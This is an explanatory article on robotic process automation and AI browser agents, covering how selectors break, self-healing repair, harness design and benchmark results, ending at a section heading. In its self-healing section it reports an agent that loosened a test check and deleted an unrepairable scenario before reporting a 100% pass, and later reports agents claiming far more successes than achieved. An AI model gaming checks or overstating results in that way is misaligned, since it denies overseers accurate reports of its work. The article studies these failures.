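# Robotic Process Automation and AI Browser Agents: Reliability and Security on Real Interfaces

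## What RPA and browser agents are, and how they are combined

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out fixed steps in other programs through their user interfaces, the windows, buttons and forms that people use. For example, an RPA program can save an address by typing it into the address field and clicking Save. A browser agent also works through a user interface, but its steps aren't written in advance. A language model repeatedly reads the web page and picks the next action, which other software carries out. Many firms already had RPA when browser agents arrived, and vendors now sell the two together.

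Processing invoices is a typical job for both RPA and browser agents. Suppose a wholesaler's supplier posts its invoices on a web portal. Each day a clerk signs in to the portal, filters the list to the last 24 hours, opens each invoice as a PDF, and types its number, date and total into the wholesaler's accounting system. The job is dull and regular, and it moves data between two unconnected programs. Microsoft's guide for people who build agents, *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, includes nearly the same job as a sample task.

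### Why firms automate through the screen

Programs normally exchange data through an API, an interface designed for software. The accounting system's API would accept an invoice as a short structured message, with the total in a field labelled as the total, and return a confirmation or an error code. The user interface presents the same information for people to read, which makes it worse for software. The total is text somewhere on the page, the confirmation may be a green banner that vanishes after three seconds, and a designer can rearrange the page without having to warn anyone whose program depends on it.

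Firms automate through the user interface because they often have no alternative. An old system may have no API, and adding one can cost more than the automation would save. A supplier may see no reason to build an API for its portal for just one customer. Oracle's *Integrate with Robotic Process Automation Tools* presents RPA as the way to connect to such applications. Microsoft makes the same case for agents, saying they can use any app or website that a person can use, but this claim gives little indication of how often they do the job correctly. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes RPA as non-invasive, because nobody has to alter the underlying system, but brittle when the interface changes.

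### Scripted robots

A scripted robot is a single RPA program whose steps and conditions are all written or recorded in advance. To record one, a user does the task once while the RPA tool captures the clicks and keystrokes, and a developer then adds loops and branches. The invoice robot's script might open the portal, enter the user name and password, set the date filter, and then, for every row in the list, download the PDF, read the total, switch to the accounting system, fill in the form and save. Each step finds its target on the screen with a selector, a rule such as "the button named Download". If no element fits the rule, the robot can do only what its developer programmed for that case, such as wait, try again or stop with an error.

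*Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (Li and Ye, 2026) follows earlier researchers in describing RPA as surface automation, with no understanding of the underlying process logic. If a supplier misplaces a decimal point and bills 100,000 euros for a box of hinges, the robot enters that amount unless someone has programmed it to check for such errors.

A firm with dozens of robots needs central software to start them, supply their passwords and keep a log. The documentation of UiPath, a large RPA vendor, describes a common arrangement in which developers design a process in a program called Studio and a robot on a Windows machine runs it. A central server program called Orchestrator stores the processes and credentials, starts jobs on demand or by trigger, and distributes them across the available machines.

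Robots run in one of two modes. An attended robot works on a person's own computer while they are signed in, and they normally start it. An unattended robot works without anyone present, usually on a separate machine. *Run desktop flows* makes the same distinction for Microsoft's RPA product and reserves unattended running for high-volume work that needs no interaction. UiPath illustrates the difference with expense reports. An attended robot may fill in and submit a report for an employee, using credentials the employee knows. It must not approve reports, because the employee could pause it just after it logged in as an approver and then approve anything. An unattended robot with its own account should approve reports instead, using a fixed rule such as an upper limit on the amount.

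An unattended robot that works through screens also needs Windows to open a desktop for it, so it needs a login for the machine itself. Only processes with no user interface can run without this login. The wholesaler's invoice robot, which a timer starts at six in the morning, therefore needs separate credentials for the machine, the portal and the accounting system.

### Browser agents

A language model produces text and cannot click on anything itself. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) explains that the model writes a tool call with parameters, and the surrounding system executes the call and can include the result in the next request to the model. In a browser agent, this system is the harness, which shows the model the page, carries out its actions and determines when to stop.

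The agent works in a loop:

1. Observe. The harness captures the page as a screenshot, as text taken from the DOM, or as both. The DOM is the tree of elements (buttons, fields, text) that a browser builds from a page's code.
2. Decide. The model receives this capture with the task and a record of earlier steps, and replies with an action, for instance a click on the first invoice.
3. Act. The harness performs the click in a real browser.
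4. Check. The harness captures the page again, and the model judges whether the invoice opened. If a cookie notice appeared instead, the next action is to close it.

The loop usually ends with a completion claim, the agent's statement that it has finished the task. It can also end when the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

Ali and colleagues write the same loop in the notation of sequential decision-making. At step $t$ the agent chooses

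$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, m_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the current observation, $m_t$ the agent's memory and $\theta$ the underlying model. The rule $\pi$ picks the action, and a second rule then updates the memory with what the agent has just seen and done. The action then moves the outside world from its state $s_t$ to a new one, $s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$. The true state $s_t$ does not appear in the agent's rule. The agent has only the observation, and the two can part company: the accounting system may already have saved the invoice while the page still shows an empty form, and an agent that goes by the page will enter it twice. The sign $\sim$ matters as well. It means that the next state is drawn from a range of possible ones, so the same click can lead to a different page tomorrow.

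Most useful work requires a login. A session is the state in which a website treats a browser as a logged-in user, usually because the browser holds a token from the login and sends it with every request. (RPA manuals also use the word for a user's login to Windows.) Software that controls the browser during a session can do whatever the user could do there. A browser agent has this power while constantly reading text written by outsiders, which exposes it to prompt injection, text in a page or document that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

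The instructions people give an agent can look much like a script. Microsoft advises users to give the full web address, name each application exactly, and list the steps of long tasks. In its sample invoice task, the agent opens a given page, sets the date filter to the last 24 hours and opens the PDF, then fills in a form at a second address and submits it without asking for confirmation. The user doesn't specify where the filter is, which box takes the total, or whether "Amount due" on the PDF belongs under "Invoice total" on the form. The model works these out again on each run.

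### A scale of run-time autonomy

Ali and colleagues place automation systems on a continuum according to how much of what to do and how to do it remains undecided until the program runs.

| | What people fix in advance | What the model settles during the run | The invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted robot | Every step and condition | Nothing | The script reads the total from a set place in the PDF and types it into a set field |
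| Fixed workflow with model steps | The order of the steps and the branches | The content of certain steps | The script fetches each PDF, a model picks out the total, and the script types it in |
| Agent that directs its own steps | The goal, the tools and the limits | Which steps to take, and how many | The model receives the instruction to enter today's invoices and finds its own way |

The line between the lower two rows follows a definition that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. Workflows run models through predefined patterns, while agents direct their own processes and use of tools. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praised the definition's clarity at a time when most people who said "agent" assumed that everyone shared their meaning. Weber reports an easier test to apply, which is whether the design or the model determines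 how many times the system calls a model. The workflow above makes ten calls for ten invoices, whereas nobody can predict how many calls the agent will make.

Most systems in business use seem to belong in the middle row. Ali and colleagues assessed ten agent platforms at a global bank's innovation laboratory, and write that most enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps. This is an impression from one programme, and they give no count, but it fits their advice that buyers look for the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome.

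That minimum can differ between neighbouring steps of one job. Li and Ye, working in financial-services IT, scored 127 tasks on how ready they were to be handed to an agent. Managing program code involved three of these tasks. An agent could do two of them entirely, but securities rules required a human approver for the review of proposed changes. In a pilot, agents completed about 95% of the work alone in the readiest class of tasks, about 70% in the second class and about 40% in the third. A firm that sets one level of autonomy for a whole process will give some steps too much and others too little.

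### Three ways to combine scripts and agents

**A model step inside a fixed workflow.** Weber finds that many established RPA and workflow platforms have added blocks that call a model, for instance to draft a reply to a customer, summarise a message or pass it to the right member of staff. The workflow still follows its fixed sequence. The model can also operate part of the interface. Microsoft describes a robot that used to break whenever a web form changed. The RPA stays as it was, and an agent now handles only the part of the interface that varies. Microsoft recommends keeping ordinary RPA wherever the screens are stable. The weak point is the handover back to the script, which will type a 1 if the model misreads a 7 as a 1. Such workflows often run unattended, and Weber notes that people see intermediate results only at the checkpoints that the designers put in.

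**An agent can be called when a script fails.** The script runs alone until it cannot find an element or a page does not respond. UiPath's *What is Healing Agent?* describes a tool that analyses the failure when it happens and tries one or more repairs, using fixed logic with AI where necessary. It might close an overlay that covers the page, adjust the selector, and then add a delay so that the page can finish loading. It can also recommend permanent changes to the script. Oracle's *Configure AI-Assisted Self-Healing Robots* describes a similar product, which recovers the failed action during the run and passes the fix on to future versions of the robot. On most mornings, the wholesaler's robot would run as its developer wrote it, and the AI would step in when the supplier redesigned the portal. This works only for failures that the script detects. If the robot finds a plausible but wrong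 field, it raises no error, so the script does not call the agent.

**An agent that calls scripts as tools.** The model decides the order of work, and scripts carry it out. According to UiPath's *Automations*, an agent in UiPath's product can run only those existing automations that a developer has added individually, each with a description of what it does and when to use it. UiPath's *API workflows* describes a similar arrangement for fixed sequences of API calls, which the agent can use without direct access to the business system or its credentials. For the invoice job, the agent could read a document from the portal, work out whether it is a new invoice, a reminder or a credit note, and call a "post invoice" script with a number, a date and a total. The agent could still supply a wrong total, but it could not change the bank account in the supplier's master record unless a developer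 had given it a tool for that.

### From screen scraping to agents for sale

The oldest ancestor of these tools is screen scraping, in which a program reads the characters another system displays and picks out values by their position. Software testing tools added the ability to record and replay a person's actions in a graphical interface. RPA vendors built on both and added ways to move data between several applications and control many robots centrally. One of these vendors, UiPath, began in Bucharest in 2005 as DeskOver, released its first desktop automation products in 2013, and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2021.

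Browser agents reached the general public in 2025. OpenAI released its agent Operator in January. Perplexity's Comet followed in July and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in October. Both are agentic browsers, which are web browsers with a browser agent built in or added as an extension. Business vendors were developing similar tools at about the same time. In April 2025 UiPath had an agent for computer use in private preview, and Microsoft announced computer use for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. Microsoft's early customers then complained that logins held up their runs and that they could not tell why a run had failed. Microsoft responded by adding stored credentials and a step-by-step replay with screenshots.

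By late 2026, RPA vendors were selling agents under their own brands. UiPath opened the public preview of Delegate, a general-purpose desktop agent, on August 25. UiPath's *Delegate release notes* (2026) say that users can type a task, speak it or record it on the screen, and can save it to run on a schedule. Traditional RPA also runs recorded tasks on a schedule, but it uses a script where Delegate uses a model. UiPath still sells scripts too, and *UiPath introduces new workflow automation, software testing features* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the company's platform as a mixture of agents, scripts and third-party applications.

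UiPath plans to sell ready-made agents that do the wholesaler's daily chore. The agents, planned for release in early 2027, will collect invoices however they arrive, check them and post them into the customer's ERP system (enterprise resource planning, the software that holds a firm's accounts, orders and stock). Dina (2026) reports in *UiPath will charge per document for its new finance AI agents* that customers will pay for each document processed. Mircea Giurcan, the UiPath director who presented the plan in Dubai, argued that "an invoice is an invoice" and that no firm's accounts payable is special enough to need its own automation project.

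## How scripted robots find screen elements, and why they break

A scripted robot has to find a button before it can click it, and it finds the button with a selector. In the wholesaler's script, the step that fetches one invoice from the supplier's portal might look like this in plain words:

```
Wait up to 30 seconds until the row's Download button is visible and enabled.
Find the element in the row that fits the selector.
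Click it.
Wait up to 60 seconds for a new PDF.
If the invoice number in the PDF differs from the number in the row, stop.
```

The script waits because a browser builds a page in pieces, and the button may appear a few seconds after the row. The last line checks the result, because otherwise the robot would continue with whatever PDF it received.

### Four kinds of selector

According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), RPA tools look for logical elements, such as a particular button, rather than fixed screen coordinates, so they can often find a button that has moved. How well this works depends on how the selector identifies the element.

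An identifier is an element's name in the page's code. A script that finds an element by its identifier still works when the element's position or appearance changes, but it fails when a programmer renames the element. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, 2016) describes an update to PHPFusion, a program for managing websites, that renamed a field from `user_name` to `AdminUsername`, after which a recorded test could no longer find it. Some sites generate identifiers automatically, and these may change without anyone deciding to change them.

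A position selector gives a path through the DOM, such as "the third cell of this row, then the button inside it". It works on pages whose programmers didn't name the elements, but adding a column can break it. A text selector finds a button by its label. It still works when the code behind the page changes, but it fails when someone rewrites the label and becomes ambiguous when several buttons share the same label.

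An image selector compares a stored picture with the screen, which helps when a program exposes no elements. It is sensitive to changes a person would hardly notice. *Adaptive Automation* (2015) lists rounded corners, a shift of one pixel and a new background among the cosmetic changes that can break an automated test.

Now suppose the supplier redesigns its portal slightly to offer order confirmations as well as invoices. It adds a new column of Download buttons just to the left of the invoice column. The designer rounds the buttons' corners, and the programmer names the order confirmation buttons `doc-1` and renames the invoice buttons from `get-invoice` to `doc-2`.

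| Selector | What it looks for | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The button named `get-invoice` | Nothing fits, and the robot stops |
| Position | The button in the row's third cell | The robot downloads the order confirmation |
| Visible text | The first button labelled "Download" | The robot downloads the order confirmation |
| Image | A picture of the square-cornered button | Nothing fits, and the robot stops |

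An order confirmation also has a number, a date and a total. If the supplier ran out of hinges after confirming the order, its total will be higher than the invoice's. The check at the end of the step would catch the mistake, because the two documents have different numbers. A selector for "the button under the heading Invoice" would have avoided the mistake, but it would stop working if someone renamed the heading.

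### Loud and silent failures

A failure is easy to notice when nothing fits the selector and the robot stops, but it is silent when the robot finds the wrong element and carries on. Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*, found an example of a selector leading to the wrong element on the home page of Zoom, the video-calling company. In September 2022 a position selector led to a button for phoning the company. Four months later it led to the "Support" button. Desktop programs have the same problem. *UFO2* (2025), which introduces a desktop agent system, warns that reordered buttons or relabelled menus can silently break RPA scripts.

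Timing faults can also either stop the robot with an error or go unnoticed. The robot stops if it looks for a button before the button appears. But suppose it sets the portal's date filter to the last 24 hours, then waits only until the buttons in the list are visible and enabled. Last week's list is still on the screen and already meets that condition, so the robot downloads old invoices. A safer script would wait until every date in the list fell within the chosen period.

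Making a script wait for the right condition can be hard. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that chose children's ages on the travel site Agoda. The script already waited for elements to be present, visible and ready for use. But when it opened the second child's menu, the first child's menu could remain in the DOM for a moment. The script would find "7 years old" in the old menu, which then vanished before the click. In other cases, a button was visible and enabled, but something else on the page covered it.

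Silent failures usually cost more because they last longer. A loud failure has a known time and an error message, so a clerk can enter that morning's invoices by hand while a developer repairs the selector. If the robot enters 40 wrong documents a day and nobody notices for ten working days, someone has to check 400 entries, correct the accounts and perhaps recover payments. The fault is also harder to find because, as Kluge and Stocco point out, a developer has to trace where the script left its intended path, which may be long before it stopped.

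A change in the robot's pace may be a warning. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (2023) proposes monitoring how much a robot's processing time varies between similar cases. This helps firms with more than a hundred automated processes, where staff can no longer watch each one. But it would miss the order confirmations, because they take as long to download as invoices.

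### How often scripts break

Most measurements of breakage come from software testing, where scripts operate websites using the same kinds of selector as scripted robots. Hammoudi recorded tests for eight open-source web applications, in work she also published with Gregg Rothermel and Paolo Tonella. She ran the tests on successive versions of each application, repairing any that broke before moving to the next version. Over 453 versions, she counted 1,065 breakages.

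| Cause of the breakage | Share |
|---|---|
| Identifier or other attribute not found | 44.5% |
| Visible text not found | 5.9% |
| Position in the DOM changed | 12.3% |
| Order among similar elements changed | 10.9% |
| Input missing, invalid or no longer on offer, or an unexpected result | 15.2% |
| Pop-up box added or removed | 5.0% |
| Page reload added or removed | 3.6% |
| Login timeout made longer or shorter | 2.6% |

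The top four rows are all selector failures and make up almost three quarters of the total. They don't show which kind of selector is most fragile. If the recording tool used attributes most often, attributes would top the table even if each one was fairly stable.

Zhang and colleagues tested scripts on live commercial websites. They used Mind2Web, a collection of recordings of people carrying out tasks on real sites. They turned the longest task from each of 120 sites into a script that found elements by identifier where possible and by absolute position in the DOM only as a last resort. The recordings dated from mid-2023, and by late 2024 all 120 scripts failed.

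The researchers repaired every script until it ran correctly at least twice. About six months later, 98 of the 120 had failed again. Small, incidental page changes caused 50 of these new failures, and some of those changes removed or altered identifiers that developers consider stable. In the first round, 99 scripts had poorly chosen selectors, but many had other faults too. In 42 scripts, the data was out of date, for example because a travel date had passed, and 30 no longer matched the steps that the site required.

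These failure rates are high partly because the scripts were long, and one broken step stops a script. If a script has 15 steps and each independently has a 90% chance of still working after six months, the chance that the whole script still works is $0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$, close to the 18% of scripts that Zhang and colleagues found still working. A short script on a stable internal system should last much longer.

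The tasks themselves last longer than the scripts. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier benchmarks. One found that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year, and the other found that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. These figures aren't directly comparable with the script failures because the samples differ. Still, all 120 scripts could be repaired, which suggests that most had failed at jobs a person could still have done.

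Both breakage studies probably undercount silent failures. They record a fault only when it stops a script or makes a check fail, so a script that clicks the wrong link but still finishes counts as a success.

### Maintenance in firms that use RPA

There is less evidence from RPA in practice, and much of it is general. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* warns that maintenance can become a heavy burden as a firm adds robots. *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* states, citing earlier research, that organisations very often spend more time on maintenance than on automating other processes. Some maintenance doesn't involve finding elements. *Maintaining the robot*, a training guide from the RPA vendor Robocorp, gives the example of a form that gains a new required field. The old selectors all still work, but the robot can't submit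 the form until someone programs it to fill in the new field.

Lameijer, de Vries and colleagues (2024), in *The implementation of Lean Six Sigma*, report on robots that helped a large Dutch financial firm review business customers under anti-money-laundering rules. The firm had expected the robots to work almost without failures, but on average only 33% of their files went through without any. Quality checkers approved 90% of the manual reviews at the first attempt. The two rates measure different things, so they can't be used to compare accuracy, but the robots left a lot of work for people to finish.

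Technical faults of all kinds caused 23% of the cases that dropped out, so broken selectors can't explain most of them. Among the cases that dropped out for process reasons, the main causes were missing customer information and customers who had left, at 43%. In the invoice example, a selector can't find the date if the supplier forgot to put it on the invoice.

### Self-healing selectors

A self-healing selector tries to find an element again after the original rule has failed. Nass and Alégroth (2022), in *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation*, introduced a method called Similo that does this with a score. While the script still works, the tool stores many properties of the element, including its name, label, size, location and the text around it. When the selector fails, the tool compares this record, $T$, with every candidate $C$ on the new page:

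$$\text{score}(T, C) = \sum_i w_i \cdot \text{sim}(T_i, C_i)$$

For each property $i$, the similarity ranges from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The weight $w_i$ is 1.5 for properties that tend to be distinctive or stable, such as the identifier, the label and the neighbouring text, and 0.5 for others, such as location and the path through the DOM. The method selects the candidate with the highest total.

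This method would probably choose the wrong button on the redesigned portal. Both new buttons have the old label and nearly the same text around them, and both score zero for name because neither has the old one. Their scores therefore differ mainly in location and path. The order confirmation's button scores slightly higher overall because it is now exactly where the invoice's button used to be.

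*Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a tool that discards a failed selector and tries a prepared list of alternatives, such as "add to bag" and "add to cart" for a shop's purchase button. If one works, the tool saves it for later runs, and if none does, it reports a failure. A variant of Similo passes the ten best candidates to a language model, which picks one.

Vendors sell self-healing as a way to avoid stoppages and reduce maintenance, and there is good evidence that it finds most moved elements. Kluge and Stocco tracked elements on the front pages of 30 popular websites through snapshots taken four months apart. Ordinary selectors no longer worked in 2,012 of 10,376 comparisons. The original Similo found the right element in 95.8% of these cases, and a version tuned on the same collection did so in 98.8%. Self-healing works better when it is used regularly, because small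 changes are easier to follow than large ones. On an older set of pages with one to five years between versions, the original method found about 80% of elements and the best version about 87%.

Kluge and Stocco also estimate that a firm with 5,000 selectors spends between $1.2 million and $8.6 million a year on repairs and could cut that by at least 96%. The dollar amounts look much too high, because the calculation takes the hours that an earlier measurement found were needed to repair tests for a whole release and applies them to every broken selector. It also treats each element that the tool fails to find as one more ordinary repair, which leaves out the main risk.

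Similo always returns an element, so when it can't find the right one, it returns a wrong one. On Zoom's page, it mistook "Sign Up Free" for "Join" because "Join" had changed its element type and "Sign Up Free" looked more like the old button. Self-healing therefore replaces many obvious failures with a few that may go unnoticed.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the failures cost. Let a loud failure cost $L$ and an unnoticed wrong choice cost $W$. If the tool finds the right element in a share $p$ of cases and a wrong one in the rest, self-healing saves money when

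$$(1-p)\,W < L.$$

With the original Similo's results on four-month changes, a wrong choice could cost up to about 23 times as much as a stoppage before the firm lost money. The limit is about 84 times for the tuned version, and only about 5 times for the original method on the older pages. These limits are pessimistic because they assume that nobody notices any of the wrong choices. But wrong matches are easier to make in business systems, which are full of tables with rows of nearly identical buttons, than on front pages, which consist mostly of links, menus and headings.

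Self-healing is probably worth having for the download button, since a wrong PDF does little harm if the next line of the script rejects it. For a button that approves a payment, stopping the script usually does less harm than risking a click on the wrong button. Kluge and Stocco's library can warn developers when the best match has a low score, but that wouldn't help in the portal example, where the wrong button scores highly. A tool should also stop when the two best candidates have almost the same score. Saving repairs automatically makes mistakes worse, because every later run then repeats the wrong choice.

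Language models can repair a wider range of faults, but their repairs need an independent check even more. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the code, the error and a labelled screenshot for each of their 98 failed scripts. It repaired 81, including 46 of the 50 that had failed because of incidental page changes. It repaired none of the few that had failed because of timing or duplicate elements. The researchers counted a script as repaired if at least one of up to five suggestions got it past the step where it had stopped, so a suggestion that clicked the wrong Download button would also count.

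A model may even change the check itself. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent repaired a test that required a value to equal 5 by making it accept any value except zero or nothing, which hid the real fault. In another case, it deleted a scenario it couldn't repair, then reported that 100% of the remaining ones had passed. The paper recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks or covers. In the invoice script, a repair tool may therefore change how the robot finds the Download button but not how it compares invoice numbers.

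## How browser agents read a page and act, and what disturbs them

At each step, a browser agent looks for the Download button in the page description its harness supplies, instead of relying on a stored selector that can go out of date. Renaming the button therefore disrupts an agent less than a script. But the description may omit the button, the model may pick the wrong one, or the click may have an unexpected effect.

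### One step, from page to click

Suppose the agent has to type an invoice total into the accounting system. The harness first lists the elements on the page and numbers them:

```
38  heading   "Invoice total (EUR)"
39  text box  "Invoice total (EUR)", required, empty
40  button    "Save"
```

The model replies with an action in a fixed format, such as "type 412.50 into 39". The harness looks up 39 in a table that links numbers to elements in the DOM, places the cursor in that element and sends the keystrokes. The page may then accept the total, add a line for tax or open a warning.

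Grounding means linking a phrase such as "the Save button" to one particular thing on the screen. Here the model only has to choose number 40. A model that works from a picture has to give a point instead, such as 640 pixels from the left edge and 910 from the top, which is hard when the target is small. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes pop-up calendars in which each day is only 24 pixels wide. A click 13 pixels left or right of a day's centre selects the day before or after, and the page accepts it without an error.

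Vardanyan, who founded the browser-agent firm FillApp, tried ChatGPT Atlas on such calendars in October 2025. Atlas often failed to select the right day, and some attempts lasted several minutes.

Element numbers can become outdated if the page changes after the harness lists its elements. While the model is deciding, number 10 may change from a Cancel button to a Delete button. Vardanyan's harness adds a version to each number and rejects any action that refers to an old list. The model then gets a new list and tries again.

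### What each kind of observation leaves out

A harness can describe the same page in several ways, and each has gaps.

| Observation | What the model receives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | The page's elements and code | How the page looks; the useful parts may drown in the rest |
| Accessibility tree | The roles, labels and states of elements | Unlabelled buttons, charts, and which element lies on top |
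| Extracted text | The words on the page | Buttons, layout, and which number belongs to which heading |
| Screenshot | A picture of the visible part | Anything the user would have to scroll to, and exact positions |
| Marked screenshot | A picture with a number on each element | Details under the numbers, which overlap on a crowded page |

The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It can be far shorter than the DOM. Vardanyan shows a weight field in a form that takes more than 100 lines of page code but only two lines in the accessibility tree. However, the tree's quality depends on the site's labels, and some applications provide almost no information for it. Google Sheets, for instance, draws its cells as a picture, so the browser has no separate element for each cell.

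Many harnesses therefore combine different types of observation. Vardanyan's harness sends the accessibility tree at every step and lets the model request a screenshot when the tree isn't enough. It passed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a collection of small browser tests, compared with about 50% for earlier agents and 95.7% for people.

The harness also cuts some of the text sent to the model. If each step added a list of 10,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), 20 steps would add 200,000, so Vardanyan's harness keeps only the latest list. A cheaper model then trims that list, instructed to shorten repetitive lists to their first five items. This cut the cost of one long task by 57%, but if a day had ten invoices, the trimming could hide five of them. The harness marks the gap so that the main model can request the missing items, but this works only if the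 model recognises that they are needed.

Vardanyan, whose firm sells a harness and so benefits from the claim, argues that such design choices matter more than the choice of model. Newer evidence partly supports this. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 55 desktop and browser tasks in 126 versions of a harness. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58 out of 100 in its worst version and 94 in its best. Claude Fable 5 ranged from 14 to 94.

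In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues changed only the format in which the model had to write its actions and coordinates. Qwen3.8 Flash Next fell from 82 to 29, while Kimi K3 rose from 33 to 88. Qwen failed one task, adding a sound file to a presentation, before clicking anything, because it put brackets around each coordinate and the harness required a plain number. The harness rejected three attempts without giving a reason, then ended the run. When Zhao and colleagues made the harness return an error message, the model recovered from the vast majority of such mistakes.

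The extreme scores exaggerate the problem, since few firms would choose the worst harness. GPT-6 Astra scored between 84 and 94 in four fifths of the versions. But Claude Fable 5 still ranged from 52 to 88 in the same proportion of versions, so a model's score in one harness is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

### What goes wrong with the invoices

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and sorted the failures into six groups. Three apply directly to the invoice job: actions with the wrong details, plans that meet only some of the conditions, and performance that declines as a task gets longer. The other three concern teams of agents, security, and benchmarks that measure the wrong thing.

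The agent can pick the wrong row. An element list may contain 40 entries that all read "button, Download", and the model has to work out from their order which one belongs to which invoice. If it is off by one, it downloads a valid but wrong invoice. The script in the previous section compared the invoice numbers every time, but an agent does so reliably only if someone builds the check into the harness.

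Ambiguous dates can also cause errors. On an invoice, 03/04/2026 means 3 April if the supplier is British and 4 March if the supplier is American, and the accounting system will accept either. A careful clerk would check the supplier's address or ask, but Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which models that lacked a required detail tended to invent a plausible one.

A pop-up can cause trouble whether an agent reads the page from a screenshot or an accessibility tree. If a warning that the login is about to expire covers the form, a screenshot shows the warning but not the fields behind it. An accessibility tree may list both, so the model may try to click a Save button that a person couldn't reach.

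The agent may also leave a form unsaved. It clicks Save, but the system rejects the invoice because the cost centre is missing. The error message appears at the top of the page, out of view. The next screenshot shows a form that looks complete, so the agent moves on to the next invoice.

Finally, the agent can get stuck in a loop. For example, when it clicks Download, the browser saves the PDF to a folder but the page stays the same, so the model treats the click as failed and tries again. Extra copies of a PDF do little harm, but repeated clicks on a payment page could send the money twice.

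How often these mistakes spoil the result depends on how often the agent notices them. Let each step go wrong with probability $q$, and let the agent notice and repair a share $r$ of its mistakes. The chance that all $n$ steps end up right is

$$\bigl(1 - q(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that gets 5% of steps wrong completes a 20-step job 36% of the time if it repairs no mistakes and 82% of the time if it repairs four in five. These figures are probably too optimistic because they treat the steps as independent. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that an agent that misses an early mistake builds its later steps on it. They cite a study in which agents completed 40–50% of short web tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks within a longer history.

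Their review also records progress. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 62% in about 18 months. People complete about 78% of the tasks. On WebVoyager, which uses popular live sites, several agents now complete 85–90% of the tasks that still work. Much of the evidence on failures comes from older models, so it is better for identifying kinds of mistakes than for estimating how often current agents make them.

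### Disturbing a page on purpose

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well browser agents cope with disturbances on a page. They built ten working websites, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a cloud file store, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each model attempted every task on a clean site and then under six kinds of disturbance. Programs checked the page after each action for milestones such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The scores below are the percentage of milestones reached, so an agent can score 50% without finishing half of its tasks.

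| Setting | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 61.4 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Decoy elements and broken-up text in the DOM | 57.9 | 55.2 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 100 |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 54.8 | 53.7 | 41.6 | 49.1 | 100 |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 54.0 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 100 |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 50.3 | 49.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 100 |
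| Some clicks must be double clicks, with a notice | 38.3 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 100 |
| Some clicks must be double clicks, with no notice | 33.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 100 |

Performance dropped most when the effect of a click changed without notice. A single click now only selected an item, and the user had to double-click to open it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 59.3% to 28.9%, and reached only 39.4% even when a notice on the page explained the rule. The human participants, who were computer science graduate students, worked out the hidden rule with less than one extra step per task.

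Many agents kept repeating actions that had already failed. Under the hidden rule, 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. An agent may have good reason to repeat an action, such as scrolling twice, and 58% of runs on the clean sites also contained repeats. The agents also overstated their success. In the worst setting, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

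The double-click result probably overstates the risk on ordinary websites, where one click is nearly always enough. It is more relevant to old business software, which often follows desktop conventions. The more common disturbances had a smaller effect, lowering the average for all eight models from about 54% to between 43% and 50%.

The scores on the clean sites should also be read with caution, because the harness that all the models shared may have caused some of the trouble. People needed seven steps per task on these sites, while the models averaged between 49 and 80, and the small o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

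These models date from 2025. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *RealGUINoise*, using GPT-5.5 for most of the agents and Claude Opus 4.8 for one. They tested 42 kinds of disturbance on saved copies of websites and a few phone apps. They counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, which is too lenient a measure for a firm that needs the first run to work.

Disturbances caused the five web agents to lose between 13.8% and 42.9% of the successes they had without them. The best agent completed 85.6% of tasks without disturbances and 71.4% with them. On average across web and phone agents, timing problems such as delays and interruptions caused the largest loss, at 35.3% of successes. Misleading or contradictory content caused a 26.7% loss, controls that behaved unexpectedly 23.1%, and changes in appearance 16.0%.

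Newer models therefore perform better on clean pages, but their performance still drops when a page is disturbed. Some of the drop may come from a ten-step limit, which leaves little room to recover. The disturbances also made the agents more likely to take unsafe actions. The Claude agent avoided actions that Wu and colleagues had classed as unsafe in 98.6% of its runs on clean pages, but in only 78.6% on disturbed pages.

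### When the connection or the server fails

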